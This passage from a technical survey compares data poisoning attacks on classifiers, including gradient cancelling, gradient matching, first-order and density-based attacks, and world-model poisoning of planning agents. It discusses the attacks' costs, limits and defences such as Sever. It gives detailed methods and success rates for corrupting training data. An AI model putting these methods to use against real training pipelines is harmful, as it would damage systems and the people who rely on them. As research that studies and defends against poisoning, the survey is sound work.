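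The averaging example shows what the attacker gives up by taking this shortcut. Nine clean numbers have a mean of 10, the poison is at 20, and the trained average is 11. With the average held at 11, the slope of the training loss in the poison is $20 - 11 = 9$. Retraining for each position of the poison gives a loss of $0.45\,(x-10)^2$ plus a constant, whose slope at 20 is also 9, so holding the average fixed gives the exact gradient. However, of the 45 units of loss the poison adds, 40.5 are its own loss and only 4.5 come from the clean numbers. The attacker wanted to move the average, but nine-tenths of the added loss comes from the model fitting the poison badly.

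An attacker still has a reason to use the combined loss, because its maximum is an upper bound on the damage to the clean data. Losses are never negative, so the combined loss is at least as large as the clean data's share of it. But an attack can raise the combined loss without raising the loss on the clean data, and zero-sum attacks on neural networks have done little damage in experiments.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, addressed a related weakness of the 2017 attack, which could not get past a defence that discards training points with a high loss. They first found decoy parameters that have a high test error but fit the training data well, then allowed only poisons with a low loss under those parameters. A model close to the decoy parameters can fit these poisons, so training on them tends to move the victim model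 towards the decoy.

Koh and colleagues tested this min-max attack, an inverse-Hessian attack and a third attack, described in the next subsection, on linear classifiers trained after a filter had removed suspicious points. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. They considered the inverse-Hessian attack too slow for large datasets and found that it sometimes got stuck in local optima. They also proved that an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that the points it accepts in each class form a convex set. This reduces the number of variables for any solver, and they also used it to speed up the inverse-Hessian attack.

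The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the test set, the clean training data and the training procedure. The models were also convex, so training reached a minimum, as the envelope theorem requires.

### Choosing the bad parameters first

An attacker can also decide in advance where training should end. Let $\hat{w}$ be a parameter vector with poor accuracy. Write $g_c$ for the average training gradient of the clean examples at $\hat{w}$, $g_p(x)$ for that of the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ for the poison budget. Training can settle at $\hat{w}$ only if the two gradients cancel:

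$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p(x) = 0 .$$

If the training loss is convex, the condition is also sufficient, because a convex loss has zero gradient only at a minimum. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues uses decoy parameters as $\hat{w}$ and looks for poisons that satisfy the condition. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are general conditions for an optimum and include this one as a simple case.

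Suppose the attacker in the averaging example wants the trained value to be 12. At 12, the nine clean numbers contribute a gradient of $9 \times (12 - 10) = 18$, and a poison with value $x$ contributes $12 - x$. The sum is zero when $x = 30$, which makes the average of the ten numbers 12. The attacker finds $x$ by solving one equation, without retraining the model or computing how its minimum moves as $x$ changes.

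Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the KKT attack to other losses and to neural networks under the name gradient cancelling. They are the same researchers who introduced TGDA. Exact cancellation may be impossible with a limited number of poisons, so they minimise the remainder

$$\tfrac12\,\big\| g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p(x)\big\|^2 .$$

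Write $r$ for the vector inside the norm, $n$ for the number of clean examples and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on one example. The gradient with respect to poison $x_j$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_{xw}\mathcal{L}(x_j, \hat{w})\; r .$$

The mixed derivative is the same kind as in the hypergradient, but the vector it multiplies is a sum of gradients instead of the solution of a linear system. Computing the product takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient. The attack starts from a random sample of clean images, computes $g_c$ once, and then repeatedly updates the images without changing their labels. The victim, a new model, trains on the result only after these updates are finished.

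Suya and colleagues (2021) also aim at a chosen parameter vector, but they add poisons in rounds. According to Lu and colleagues, this takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to retrain the model in every round.

The attack's effectiveness now depends heavily on the choice of $\hat{w}$. Lu and colleagues mostly took it from parameter corruption, a technique that directly overwrites a trained model's parameters, within a limit on how far they may move. Real attackers can rarely do this, but the technique is an effective source of targets. On MNIST, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 24.78 percentage points with a relative parameter change of at most 0.5. TGDA changed the same network's parameters more, by a relative 0.74, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.11 points. A smaller change can therefore do more damage if it is in the right direction.

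With a 3% budget, the accuracy drops after retraining were as follows, in percentage points:

| Victim and data | Gradient cancelling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 22.97 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 6.10 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

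Gradient cancelling did at least twice as much damage as the other attacks in every row, without using the Hessian. Part of the margin on MNIST came from poisons with values that no real image has. Clipping the poisons to the range of the clean images reduced the drop for logistic regression from about 23 points to 11, and the drop for the convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.87. Both are still several times the drop from TGDA.

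The target seems to account for most of the rest. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues set $\hat{w}$ to the parameters that TGDA had produced with a budget of 100%. With a 3% budget, gradient cancelling then lowered the accuracy of the three MNIST models by 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points, slightly less than TGDA had managed with the same budget. Its derivatives take less computation, but they had not made the poisons any stronger. In the main experiment, it had helped to aim at a much worse model.

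Rescaling the target can help too. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing which class it picks, and the gradients at a less confident target are easier to cancel. This nearly doubled the drop for logistic regression, from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

The method has two weaknesses. With a small budget, there may be no poisons that cancel the clean gradient, so the victim ends up somewhere between the clean model and the target. For neural networks, a zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that training will reach $\hat{w}$, because the loss has many stationary points and some are saddles, which gradient descent tends to leave. Lu and colleagues mention that an attacker could add requirements on curvature or stability. These would make the target more reliable but bring back some of the computation the method avoids.

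### Gradient matching

Gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* introduced for targeted attacks, influences the direction of training instead of its end point. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, training on it would lower the attacker's loss. A clean-label attacker cannot add a mislabelled image, but can alter other images until their training gradient resembles the one that the mislabelled target would have produced.

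The method follows from a single training step. If the victim moves from $w$ to $w - \eta\,\nabla_w f$, the attacker's loss changes to approximately

$$\ell(w) - \eta\,\nabla_w\ell\cdot\nabla_w f .$$

The loss falls when the training gradient points in a similar direction to $\nabla_w\ell$, the gradient of the attacker's loss. The poisons affect this expression only through their share of $\nabla_w f$. Its gradient with respect to the poisons is

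$$-\,\eta\,\nabla_{xw} f\;\nabla_w\ell ,$$

whereas the hypergradient, when the direct term is zero, is

$$-\,\nabla_{xw} f\,\left(\nabla_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\nabla_w\ell .$$

At the same parameters, the two are equal if the inverse Hessian is $\eta$ times the identity matrix, which means the curvature is $1/\eta$ in every direction. If the Hessian is some other positive multiple of the identity, they differ only in length. Maximising the inner product of the two gradients is therefore the same as following the hypergradient while assuming that the training loss curves equally in all directions.

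Real networks don't satisfy this assumption. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the rule gives the direction $(1,\ 0.1)$, which achieves only 20% of the possible increase in the attacker's loss if the victim trains to convergence. That example makes gradient matching look like a poor approximation.

However, an attacker may not need to predict where training will end if the poisons push the model the right way at every step. *Witches' Brew* supports this with a classical result on gradient descent. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between the training gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss, and let $C$ be a constant that limits how fast the latter gradient can change. A training step of size $\eta$ is certain to lower the attacker's loss if

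$$\eta\, C < \cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla_w\ell\|}{\|\nabla_w f\|} .$$

If the angle also stays below 90 degrees by a fixed margin after a certain point in training, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, and the victim reaches a stationary point of that loss. Curvature only limits the step size here, so the attacker never has to compute or invert it.

Keeping the gradients aligned is difficult because the attacker aligns them at one parameter vector, that of a model trained on clean data, while the victim starts from random parameters and passes through many others. The theorem assumes that the alignment carries over. In measurements taken while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average alignment stayed positive throughout with the poisoned data. With clean data it became negative after the first phase of training, so ordinary training was raising the attacker's loss. This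 is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, at least in that network.

The published attack doesn't use the plain inner product, which an attacker could increase just by making the poisons' gradient longer. It maximises the cosine of the angle instead. Write $a$ for $\nabla_w\ell$ and $g$ for the poisons' gradient. The choice of measure determines which vector the attacker multiplies by the mixed derivative:

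- for the inner product, $a$;
- for the squared error $\tfrac12\|a-g\|^2$, the difference $a - g$;
- for the cosine, up to a positive factor, $a - \dfrac{a\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g$.

The cosine removes the part of $a$ that already lies along $g$, so it corrects only the direction. If $g$ points in the same direction as $a$ but is half as long, the squared error still favours a longer $g$, while the cosine is already at its maximum. Gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so matching a length at one parameter vector is of little use later.

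The experimental results mostly support this reasoning. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 16 of its 255 levels, the attack succeeded in 91.25% of trials with the cosine and 61.25% with the squared error. A trial succeeded only if a newly trained ResNet-18 put the target image in the attacker's class. Each figure covers ten target images, with eight trained networks per image, and the standard errors are about 6 and 10 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The squared error did better in networks with a width below 16 (the standard is 64), but unlike the cosine, it did not improve as width increased.

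Since the attacker needs only the poisoned images and one trained model, the method can handle large datasets. Attacking ImageNet, which has over a million training images, took less than four GPU hours. The researchers estimate that MetaPoison, which unrolls training, would need more than 500 GPU days, and they also found it less successful. Their own attack succeeded against ResNet-18 80% of the time with 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and changes of at most 8 levels per pixel.

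The saved computation was useful elsewhere in the attack. The researchers ran 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starts and randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the poisons at every step, as a victim might do in training. Cutting the steps to 50 reduced the success rate to 40%, and leaving out the random transformations when the victim used them reduced it to 32.5%. Either change lowered the success rate more than replacing the cosine with the squared error did, which suggests that a quickly computed gradient applied many times under realistic conditions can be more useful than an accurate one that takes too much computation to use often.

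Gradient matching works less well when the attacker has several target images. With a 1% budget, the success rate per image was 90% for one target, 65% for two and about 36% for four. The gradients of unrelated target images point in different directions, and a small set of poisons cannot match them all. An indiscriminate attack is an extreme case of this problem, and gradient matching was much weaker than gradient cancelling there.

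Lu and colleagues also object that gradient matching doesn't control the victim's final parameters, since it usually aligns only the gradients' directions. In a small linear regression experiment, gradient cancelling produced the same target model with every budget they tried, while gradient matching produced a model that changed with the budget. This matters little for a targeted attack, because the attacker needs one wrong answer and does not care which parameters produce it.

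### Removing the mixed derivative

Gradient matching still requires a second derivative, because it differentiates a gradient with respect to pixels. Zheng and Li's *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (INFOCOM 2021) replaces this remaining second derivative with a difference of two ordinary gradients.

Their reasoning begins with the update the attacker would like the victim to make, which is a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient of the attacker's loss. Training will make this update only if it lowers the training loss on the perturbed data. Otherwise the model would do better to stay where it is. Expanding both sides of that condition to first order gives a direction in which to move the poisons:

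$$\nabla_x f(x, w) - \nabla_x f\big(x,\ w - \alpha\nabla_w\ell\big) .$$

Each term measures how changing the pixels would affect the training loss, the first at the current parameters and the second at the ones the attacker wants. Moving the pixels along the difference makes the attacker's parameters fit the poisons better relative to the current ones.

Zheng and Li also derive a second-order attack from one step of the victim's training. It moves the poisons along $\nabla_{xw} f\,\nabla_w\ell$, the same direction as gradient matching with an inner product. When $\alpha$ is small, the difference above is approximately $\alpha$ times this vector, so their first-order method approximates the second-order one. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already used this approximation for the last step of their hypergradient, but Zheng and Li use it without the inverse Hessian.

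Removing second derivatives saves less time than one might expect. With 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a crafting step on one ResNet-20 took 48.1 seconds without them, compared with 95.4 for MetaPoison. On a small convolutional network, it took 16.0 seconds compared with 25.4. The algorithm also trains its surrogate models during each step, and simpler derivatives don't shorten that training.

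The attack succeeded in 88 of 90 attempts when the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Zheng and Li describe this success rate as comparable to MetaPoison's, but they do not list MetaPoison's rates beside their own. The 90 attempts cover only three target images for each of three architectures, and every target was a bird that the attacker wanted classified as a dog. The poisons also contained a faint copy of the target image, at 10% strength, which may have contributed to the attack's success along with the derivatives. The results show that the approximation is good enough for a strong attack, but a comparison with Zheng and Li's own second-order version would have better tested what the approximation loses.

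### Poisoning a linear classifier without its gradients

Cinà, Vascon and colleagues go further in *The Hammer and the Nut* and drop the victim's loss altogether. The hammer is bilevel optimisation and the nut is a linear classifier, which they argue an attacker can break with much less effort.

Their attack chooses a class $y_t$, finds the place where examples of that class are most densely packed, and puts a poison there with a different label. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary between two classes, so it cannot make an exception for a few points in the middle of one of them. Enough such points make the classes impossible to separate. To measure density, the attacker adds up a smooth bump around each known example $x_i$ of the class,

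$$P(x \mid y_t) \propto \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between examples, and climbs towards higher values by gradient ascent. The gradient involves only the attacker's own sample of data. The attacker needs neither the victim's training set nor its parameters, and never trains a model.

The attack also reduces the number of variables by building each poison as a weighted mixture of a few real images and optimising only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for MNIST images with 784 pixels, and thirty for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values.

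Cinà and colleagues compared it with bilevel attacks on two-class problems, using the method of Biggio and colleagues for SVMs and a later attack for logistic regression. They had 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10. According to them, the density attack lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and by more when the victim used weaker regularisation, which is a penalty on large parameters. The times to create a full set of poisons, making up 20% of the training data, were very different. With the stronger regularisation they were, in seconds:

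| Task | Classifier | Bilevel attack | Density attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 against 0 | SVM | 123 | 11 |
| MNIST, 4 against 0 | Logistic regression | 261 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, frog against ship | SVM | 116 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, frog against ship | Logistic regression | 16,851 | 9 |

In the last row, the bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours for 75 poisons.

The two methods put their poisons in very different places. In a two-dimensional example, the bilevel loss was highest in a far corner of the plane, while the density attack put its poison at the centre of a cluster. If such different poisons do similar damage, the damage did not depend on solving the bilevel problem precisely. However, many attacks would do well with a fifth of the training data deliberately mislabelled, and a person checking the labels would quickly notice a typical 4 marked as a 0. The argument also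 assumes that the victim model cannot fit exceptions, which a neural network often can. Cinà and colleagues leave non-linear classifiers to future work.

### First-order solvers for the bilevel problem

An attacker who is unwilling to replace the bilevel problem can still solve it with first derivatives alone. One approach turns the requirement that the model be fully trained into a constraint on how far it is from its minimum. The attacker treats the parameters $w$ as a second set of variables and defines the gap

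$$q(x, w) = f(x, w) - \min_{w'} f(x, w') .$$

The gap cannot be negative, and it is zero only when $w$ minimises the training loss. The attacker now improves their own loss while keeping the gap close to zero. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of the minimum with respect to the poisons is just $\nabla_x f(x, w_*)$, so

$$\nabla_x q = \nabla_x f(x, w) - \nabla_x f(x, w_*), \qquad \nabla_w q = \nabla_w f(x, w) .$$

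All of these are ordinary gradients. The attacker runs some training steps to estimate $w_*$, then moves $x$ and $w$ together in a direction that reduces both the attacker's loss and the gap.

The solver avoids computing the Hessian, but curvature still affects it through the difference between gradients at two parameter values. In the averaging example, the gap is $5\,(w - w_*)^2$, where the 5 is half the Hessian. Exactly at the minimum, both gradients of the gap are zero, so they don't show how $w_*$ will respond to the poisons. The solver can only approximate that response, and to do so it must let $w$ move away from the minimum.

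*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a solver of this type, modelled on a method called BOME. The victim is an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The developer periodically fine-tunes the world model on recorded experience, and the attacker can change the outcome in a small fraction of the records.

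The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for a harmful world model that is still close to the real environment. This is a bilevel problem because the harm depends on how the agent will plan with the altered model. The attacker lets the agent adapt for several steps and then applies the first-order solver, using Hu and colleagues' formula for how the agent's expected reward changes with the world model's parameters. In the second stage, the attacker selects the records that are least consistent with the harmful model and alters their outcomes by gradient matching, so that fine-tuning moves the victim's world model towards the harmful one.

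The design combines several of the methods that need less computation. It first chooses bad parameters, as gradient cancelling does, and then matches the direction of the gradient instead of differentiating through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report large losses of performance on simulated control tasks and find that both stages are necessary. They consider differentiating through the agent's response to each change in its world model computationally prohibitive, so a first-order method may be the only practical choice for agents of this kind. In the main experiments, however, the attacker has the unusual advantage of knowing the pretrained weights, and can therefore match gradients at the exact parameters from which the victim begins fine-tuning. If the victim trains from a random start, the attacker doesn't know its parameters, and the gradients may not match there.

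## The case that the victim, the data and the threat model set the limit

Hu and colleagues' attacker gained its advantage from access to the victim, not from the loss or the derivatives. The third, sceptical view applies this to poisoning in general. If the victim, the data and the threat model mostly determine the damage, attackers who refine their loss or solver are improving the less important part of the attack.

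### How much poison a target model requires

Gradient cancelling looks for poisons whose gradient offsets that of the clean data at a chosen bad parameter vector $\hat{w}$. In their 2023 paper on the method, Lu and colleagues also studied when such poisons exist. For many classifiers, they found a threshold for the poison budget below which no poisons can make training settle at $\hat{w}$, however the attacker computes them.

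The threshold exists because one example can only push the parameters so hard. Take logistic regression with two classes, and let an example's margin $t$ be the model's output for it, counted as positive if the model classifies it correctly and negative if not. The inner product of $\hat{w}$ with the cancelling condition $g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0$ gives one equation between numbers. The clean data contribute $\hat{w}\cdot g_c$ to it, and a poison with margin $t$ contributes

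$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

This is never below about −0.28, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. If the clean contribution is positive, the poisons must supply an equal negative amount, so the budget has to satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \tau = \frac{\hat{w}\cdot g_c}{0.28} .$$

The clean contribution is positive when a less confident version of the target would fit the clean data better, as one would expect if the target makes many confident mistakes. The poisons then have to pull towards more confidence. An example that the target gets wrong pulls the opposite way, because more confidence would raise its loss. An example that the target gets right by a wide margin has almost no loss left to reduce. Only examples that the target gets right by a moderate margin help the attacker, and none contributes more than 0.28.

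Squared error has no such limit, because an example's influence grows with its distance. In the averaging example, a single poison can move the average to any value, even with thousands of clean numbers, if it can be placed far enough away. Lu and colleagues proved that the same is true of least-squares regression for any budget above zero. In their experiment, the poisons moved further from the clean data as the budget shrank, so restricting the permitted values would remove much of this freedom.

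They tested the threshold with logistic regression on an artificial dataset of 200 points. The attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget reached the threshold, but not when it was smaller.

Another example from Lu and colleagues has three training points on a line, with positive points at −1 and 1 and a negative point at 0. No single cut can separate the classes, and the trained model gives every point a probability of 2/3 of being positive. If the attacker wants the same model with its parameters doubled, which raises the probability to 4/5, the threshold is about 0.67, or two poisons for every three clean points. Lu and colleagues tried a budget of 0.52, and gradient cancelling failed at every step size. When they divided the target parameters by 1.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.51, it succeeded immediately.

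However, the doubled model classifies every point as the clean model does, so the attacker would have to add two-thirds as much data as the victim has without causing any extra errors. If the target is instead the trained parameters with their values halved, the threshold is zero. The threshold therefore applies to reaching one exact parameter vector and doesn't limit the damage, since another vector with equal or lower accuracy may need much less poison.

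The benchmark results confirm this. The table gives each target's threshold and accuracy drop, and the drop after retraining on poisons made by gradient cancelling at three budgets. Drops are in percentage points, and a threshold of 1.15 means 115 poisons for every 100 clean examples.

| Victim and data | Threshold | Target's drop | 3% budget | 100% budget | Budget at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
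| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.48 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the threshold, the retrained models lose nearly as much accuracy as the target. But a 3% budget, which is 1% to 3% of the threshold, already causes 30% to 63% of the target's accuracy drop. The thresholds are also less certain than in the two-class case. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better, but the bound they proved for several classes is about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet. For neural networks, a budget above the bound is necessary to reach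 the target but may not be sufficient.

The budget clearly matters, as the third view predicts. Raising it from 3% to 100% increased the accuracy that ResNet-18 lost to TGDA from 5.54 to 17.21 points. But the choice of attack can matter as much. On MNIST, gradient cancelling with a 3% budget did more damage to logistic regression and the convolutional network than TGDA did with a 100% budget, even after clipping to valid pixel values. This is strong evidence against any version of the third view in which the attacker's choices hardly count.

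### Why some datasets resist poisoning

In *What Distributions Are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why linear classifiers resist the best known attacks on some datasets, even without any defence, while the same attacks do serious damage on others. They worked out what the best possible attack would do when each class follows a normal distribution. They proved that a linear classifier is robust if the classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the set of permitted poisons is small. They concluded that these properties largely explain why results vary so much between benchmarks.

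A simple classifier shows why all three conditions matter. Suppose it puts its boundary halfway between the means of two classes. Class A lies between −1 and 1, with a mean of 0, and class B lies between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker replaces 3% of class B's examples with poisons. If poisons can go no lower than −10, class B's mean falls to 9.4 and the boundary moves to 4.7, which causes no errors because no clean examples lie between 4.7 and 5. If the classes were closer together or more spread out, the same small movement would misclassify some examples. If poisons can go as low as −300, the boundary moves to 0.35, and the classifier mislabels the part of class A above it. The attacker places the poisons optimally in each case, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the data and the permitted range.

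The theory concerns linear learners, but the effect of poisoning on neural networks also differs greatly between datasets. With a 3% budget, TGDA lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by 1.11 points on MNIST and 4.29 on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues (2022) concluded that MNIST may be harder to poison. The two networks weren't identical, and the CIFAR-10 network was much less accurate before poisoning (69.44% against 99.13%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

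The type of model can matter even more than the dataset. Label flips with a 3% budget lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 1.52 points. With one mislabelled image for every clean one, the fully connected network lost only 0.1 points and the convolutional network 0.07. These networks can apparently tolerate many wrong labels, so the density attack of Cinà and colleagues may not work on them.

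### When the victim retunes its regularisation

Most attacks assume that the victim keeps the same hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) whatever the training data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that this assumption exaggerates the damage. They focus on the regularisation strength $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on large parameters. Victims often choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data, so poisoned training data may change the value they choose.

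Suppose nine clean numbers have a mean of 1 and the victim adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ to its training loss. The trained value $w$ is then the sum of the numbers divided by $n + \lambda$, where $n$ is how many numbers there are. Without poison, the best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which gives $w = 1$. A poisoned point at 11 raises the sum to 20, so a victim that keeps $\lambda = 0$ gets $w = 2$. A victim that checks its estimate against clean held-out data will raise $\lambda$ to 10, which brings $w$ back to 1. But without an attack, $\lambda = 10$ would have been a bad choice, giving $w = 9/19$, or about 0.47.

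Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the same pattern for logistic regression and deep networks on image datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. A fixed high $\lambda$ lowers accuracy when there is no attack, while a fixed low $\lambda$ leaves the model vulnerable to poisoning. When the victim chose $\lambda$ using a small set of trusted data, $\lambda$ rose with the number of poisons and reduced the damage. In deep networks, the attack could affect the later layers more, and using a different $\lambda$ for each layer helped.

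An attacker who expects the victim to retune can adapt. In the example, a poison at −9 brings the sum to zero, so $w = 0$ for every $\lambda$ and the victim cannot repair the damage by shrinking the parameter further. At $\lambda = 0$, poisons at 11 and −9 do equal damage, but only the one at −9 still works after retuning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore include the victim's choice of $\lambda$ in the outer problem:

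$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*),\quad \max_{D_p}\ \ell(w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_w\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w).$$

The attacker adjusts the poisons while the victim adjusts the regularisation strength $\lambda$, both using hypergradients computed by unrolling. Regularisation still reduced the damage when the attacker took retuning into account, so the earlier overestimates of damage were not only due to attackers failing to anticipate retuning.

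This is a problem for comparing attacks as well as for estimating damage, because two attacks that look equally strong at one fixed $\lambda$ may differ greatly once the victim retunes it. The protection also depends on trusted held-out data, which a victim may not have. Regularisation can also interfere with other defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention that, in Koh and colleagues' results for a linear SVM, stronger regularisation sometimes made outlier detectors less effective.

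### Poisons crafted for a different model

Attackers may not know the victim's architecture. Lu and colleagues tested TGDA in this situation by crafting poisons on one type of MNIST model and training the others on them. With a 3% budget, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Poisons crafted on | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
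| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poisons crafted on logistic regression had almost no effect on either network. Poisons crafted on the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of all three models, and they lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.43 points more than the poisons crafted on logistic regression did. That difference is several times the spread of 0.07 that Lu and colleagues measured over three ordinary runs against logistic regression.

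This result is hard to explain if poisons get their strength from accurate hypergradients. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the assumptions of implicit differentiation hold better there than in a neural network. An attack that came close to the best poisons for logistic regression should have done at least as well as poisons made for another model. TGDA must have stopped well short of the best poisons, perhaps because of its generator or a poor local optimum.

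The table partly supports the third view. The convolutional network lost at most 1.11 points whichever surrogate model the attacker used to craft the poisons, while logistic regression lost up to 3.22. But the damage to logistic regression also varied by a factor of about 25 depending on the surrogate. The attacker chooses the surrogate, although that choice is neither a loss nor a way of computing derivatives.

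### What defences remove

Sever, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, computes the training gradient of each example and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes the examples that stand out along that direction. Lu and colleagues compared it on MNIST with a defence that removes the examples with the greatest estimated influence on the model, and with MaxUp, which trains on the hardest of several randomly altered copies of each image. Both removal defences discarded 3% of the training data. TGDA's accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

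| Victim | No defence | Sever | Influence defence | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.13 | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues write that Sever "significantly" reduced the attack's effectiveness. That is defensible for logistic regression, where Sever reduced the loss of accuracy by 24%. For the two networks it reduced the loss by only 12% (18 and 13 images in a test set of 10,000), so "slightly" would be more accurate. These reductions are probably real, since they exceed the spread of 0.01 to 0.02 points between undefended runs, but Lu and colleagues give no statistical test.

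The word "significantly" better describes the results for gradient cancelling. With a 3% budget, Sever reduced the accuracy drops from this attack by 42% to 47%. For the convolutional network, the drop fell from 9.55 to 5.55 points. Clipping the poisons to valid pixel values made them harder to remove, and Sever then reduced the damage by only 14% to 30%. Gradient cancelling's poisons were easier to detect than TGDA's, but even with clipping and Sever, they did more damage to all three models than TGDA's did with no defence.

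A defence can also do more harm than the attack. Deep partition aggregation divides the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote, so each poisoned example affects only one vote. With 1,200 parts and a poison budget of 0.8%, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But dividing the data had already lowered the network's clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, a bigger loss than the undefended attack caused. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression, where it saved 3.57 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

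### Attackers who can act during training

Some extra powers help the attacker very little. When Lu and colleagues used gradient cancelling to replace a random 3% of the training data instead of adding to it, the accuracy drop rose only from 22.97 to 23.10 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 9.62 points for the convolutional network.

Acting at every training step is far more useful for an attacker. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the model's current parameters before each step and adds new poisons to each batch. The attacker cannot see the clean examples in the batch but has a separate sample of similar data.

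At each step, the attacker chooses a harmful gradient without considering whether any image could produce it, then adjusts a set of images until their training gradient is as close to it as possible. This is gradient inversion, which researchers developed to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that participants share in distributed training. In a privacy attack, a matching image exists because the gradient was computed from one, but in a poisoning attack the gradient is the attacker's choice and a match may not exist.

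The attack is similar to gradient matching, except that the attacker sees the current parameters after each step and can craft new poisons for them, so it doesn't need a hypergradient. The most effective version took its harmful gradient from an earlier attack called Little is Enough, which shifts each coordinate of the average clean gradient by a multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation.

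Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When poisons made up 1% of each batch, three of four runs diverged, although every poison was a valid image. Attacks that fix their poisons before training, including gradient cancelling, have done far less damage on CIFAR-10.

However, the budgets are not directly comparable. An attacker who makes new poisons at every step for 50 epochs supplies about half as many different images as the training set contains, even though each batch is only 1% poison.

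The victim's optimiser also made a large difference. When the victim used Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, the same attack with 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison, the best accuracy was 62.1%, though the model took 22 epochs to reach it instead of 4. The attack was weak against Adam mostly because the attacker had to submit images. An attacker who could submit gradients directly reduced the accuracy of a victim using Adam to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, with only 1% contamination.

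Tighter limits on the images weakened the attack further, and early stopping limited its effects. The attack was also much less successful against vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, and it needed more poison against them. These results strongly support the third view, because changes in access, optimiser and architecture turned a nearly complete failure of training into a small loss of accuracy, or the reverse.

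*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient inversion without access to the victim during training. The attack targets rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example passes no gradient back and stops learning. The attacker puts a separate copy of the network into a state that favours this failure, records the training gradients in that state, and creates images that produce similar gradients. The victim starts from its own random parameters and shuffles the data.

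On MNIST, adding 200 such images with the same label to 60,000 clean ones left a fully connected network at about 86% to 88% accuracy after five epochs in most cases, compared with about 96% after clean training. TGDA lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 1.50 points with a 3% budget, but that network had trained for much longer.

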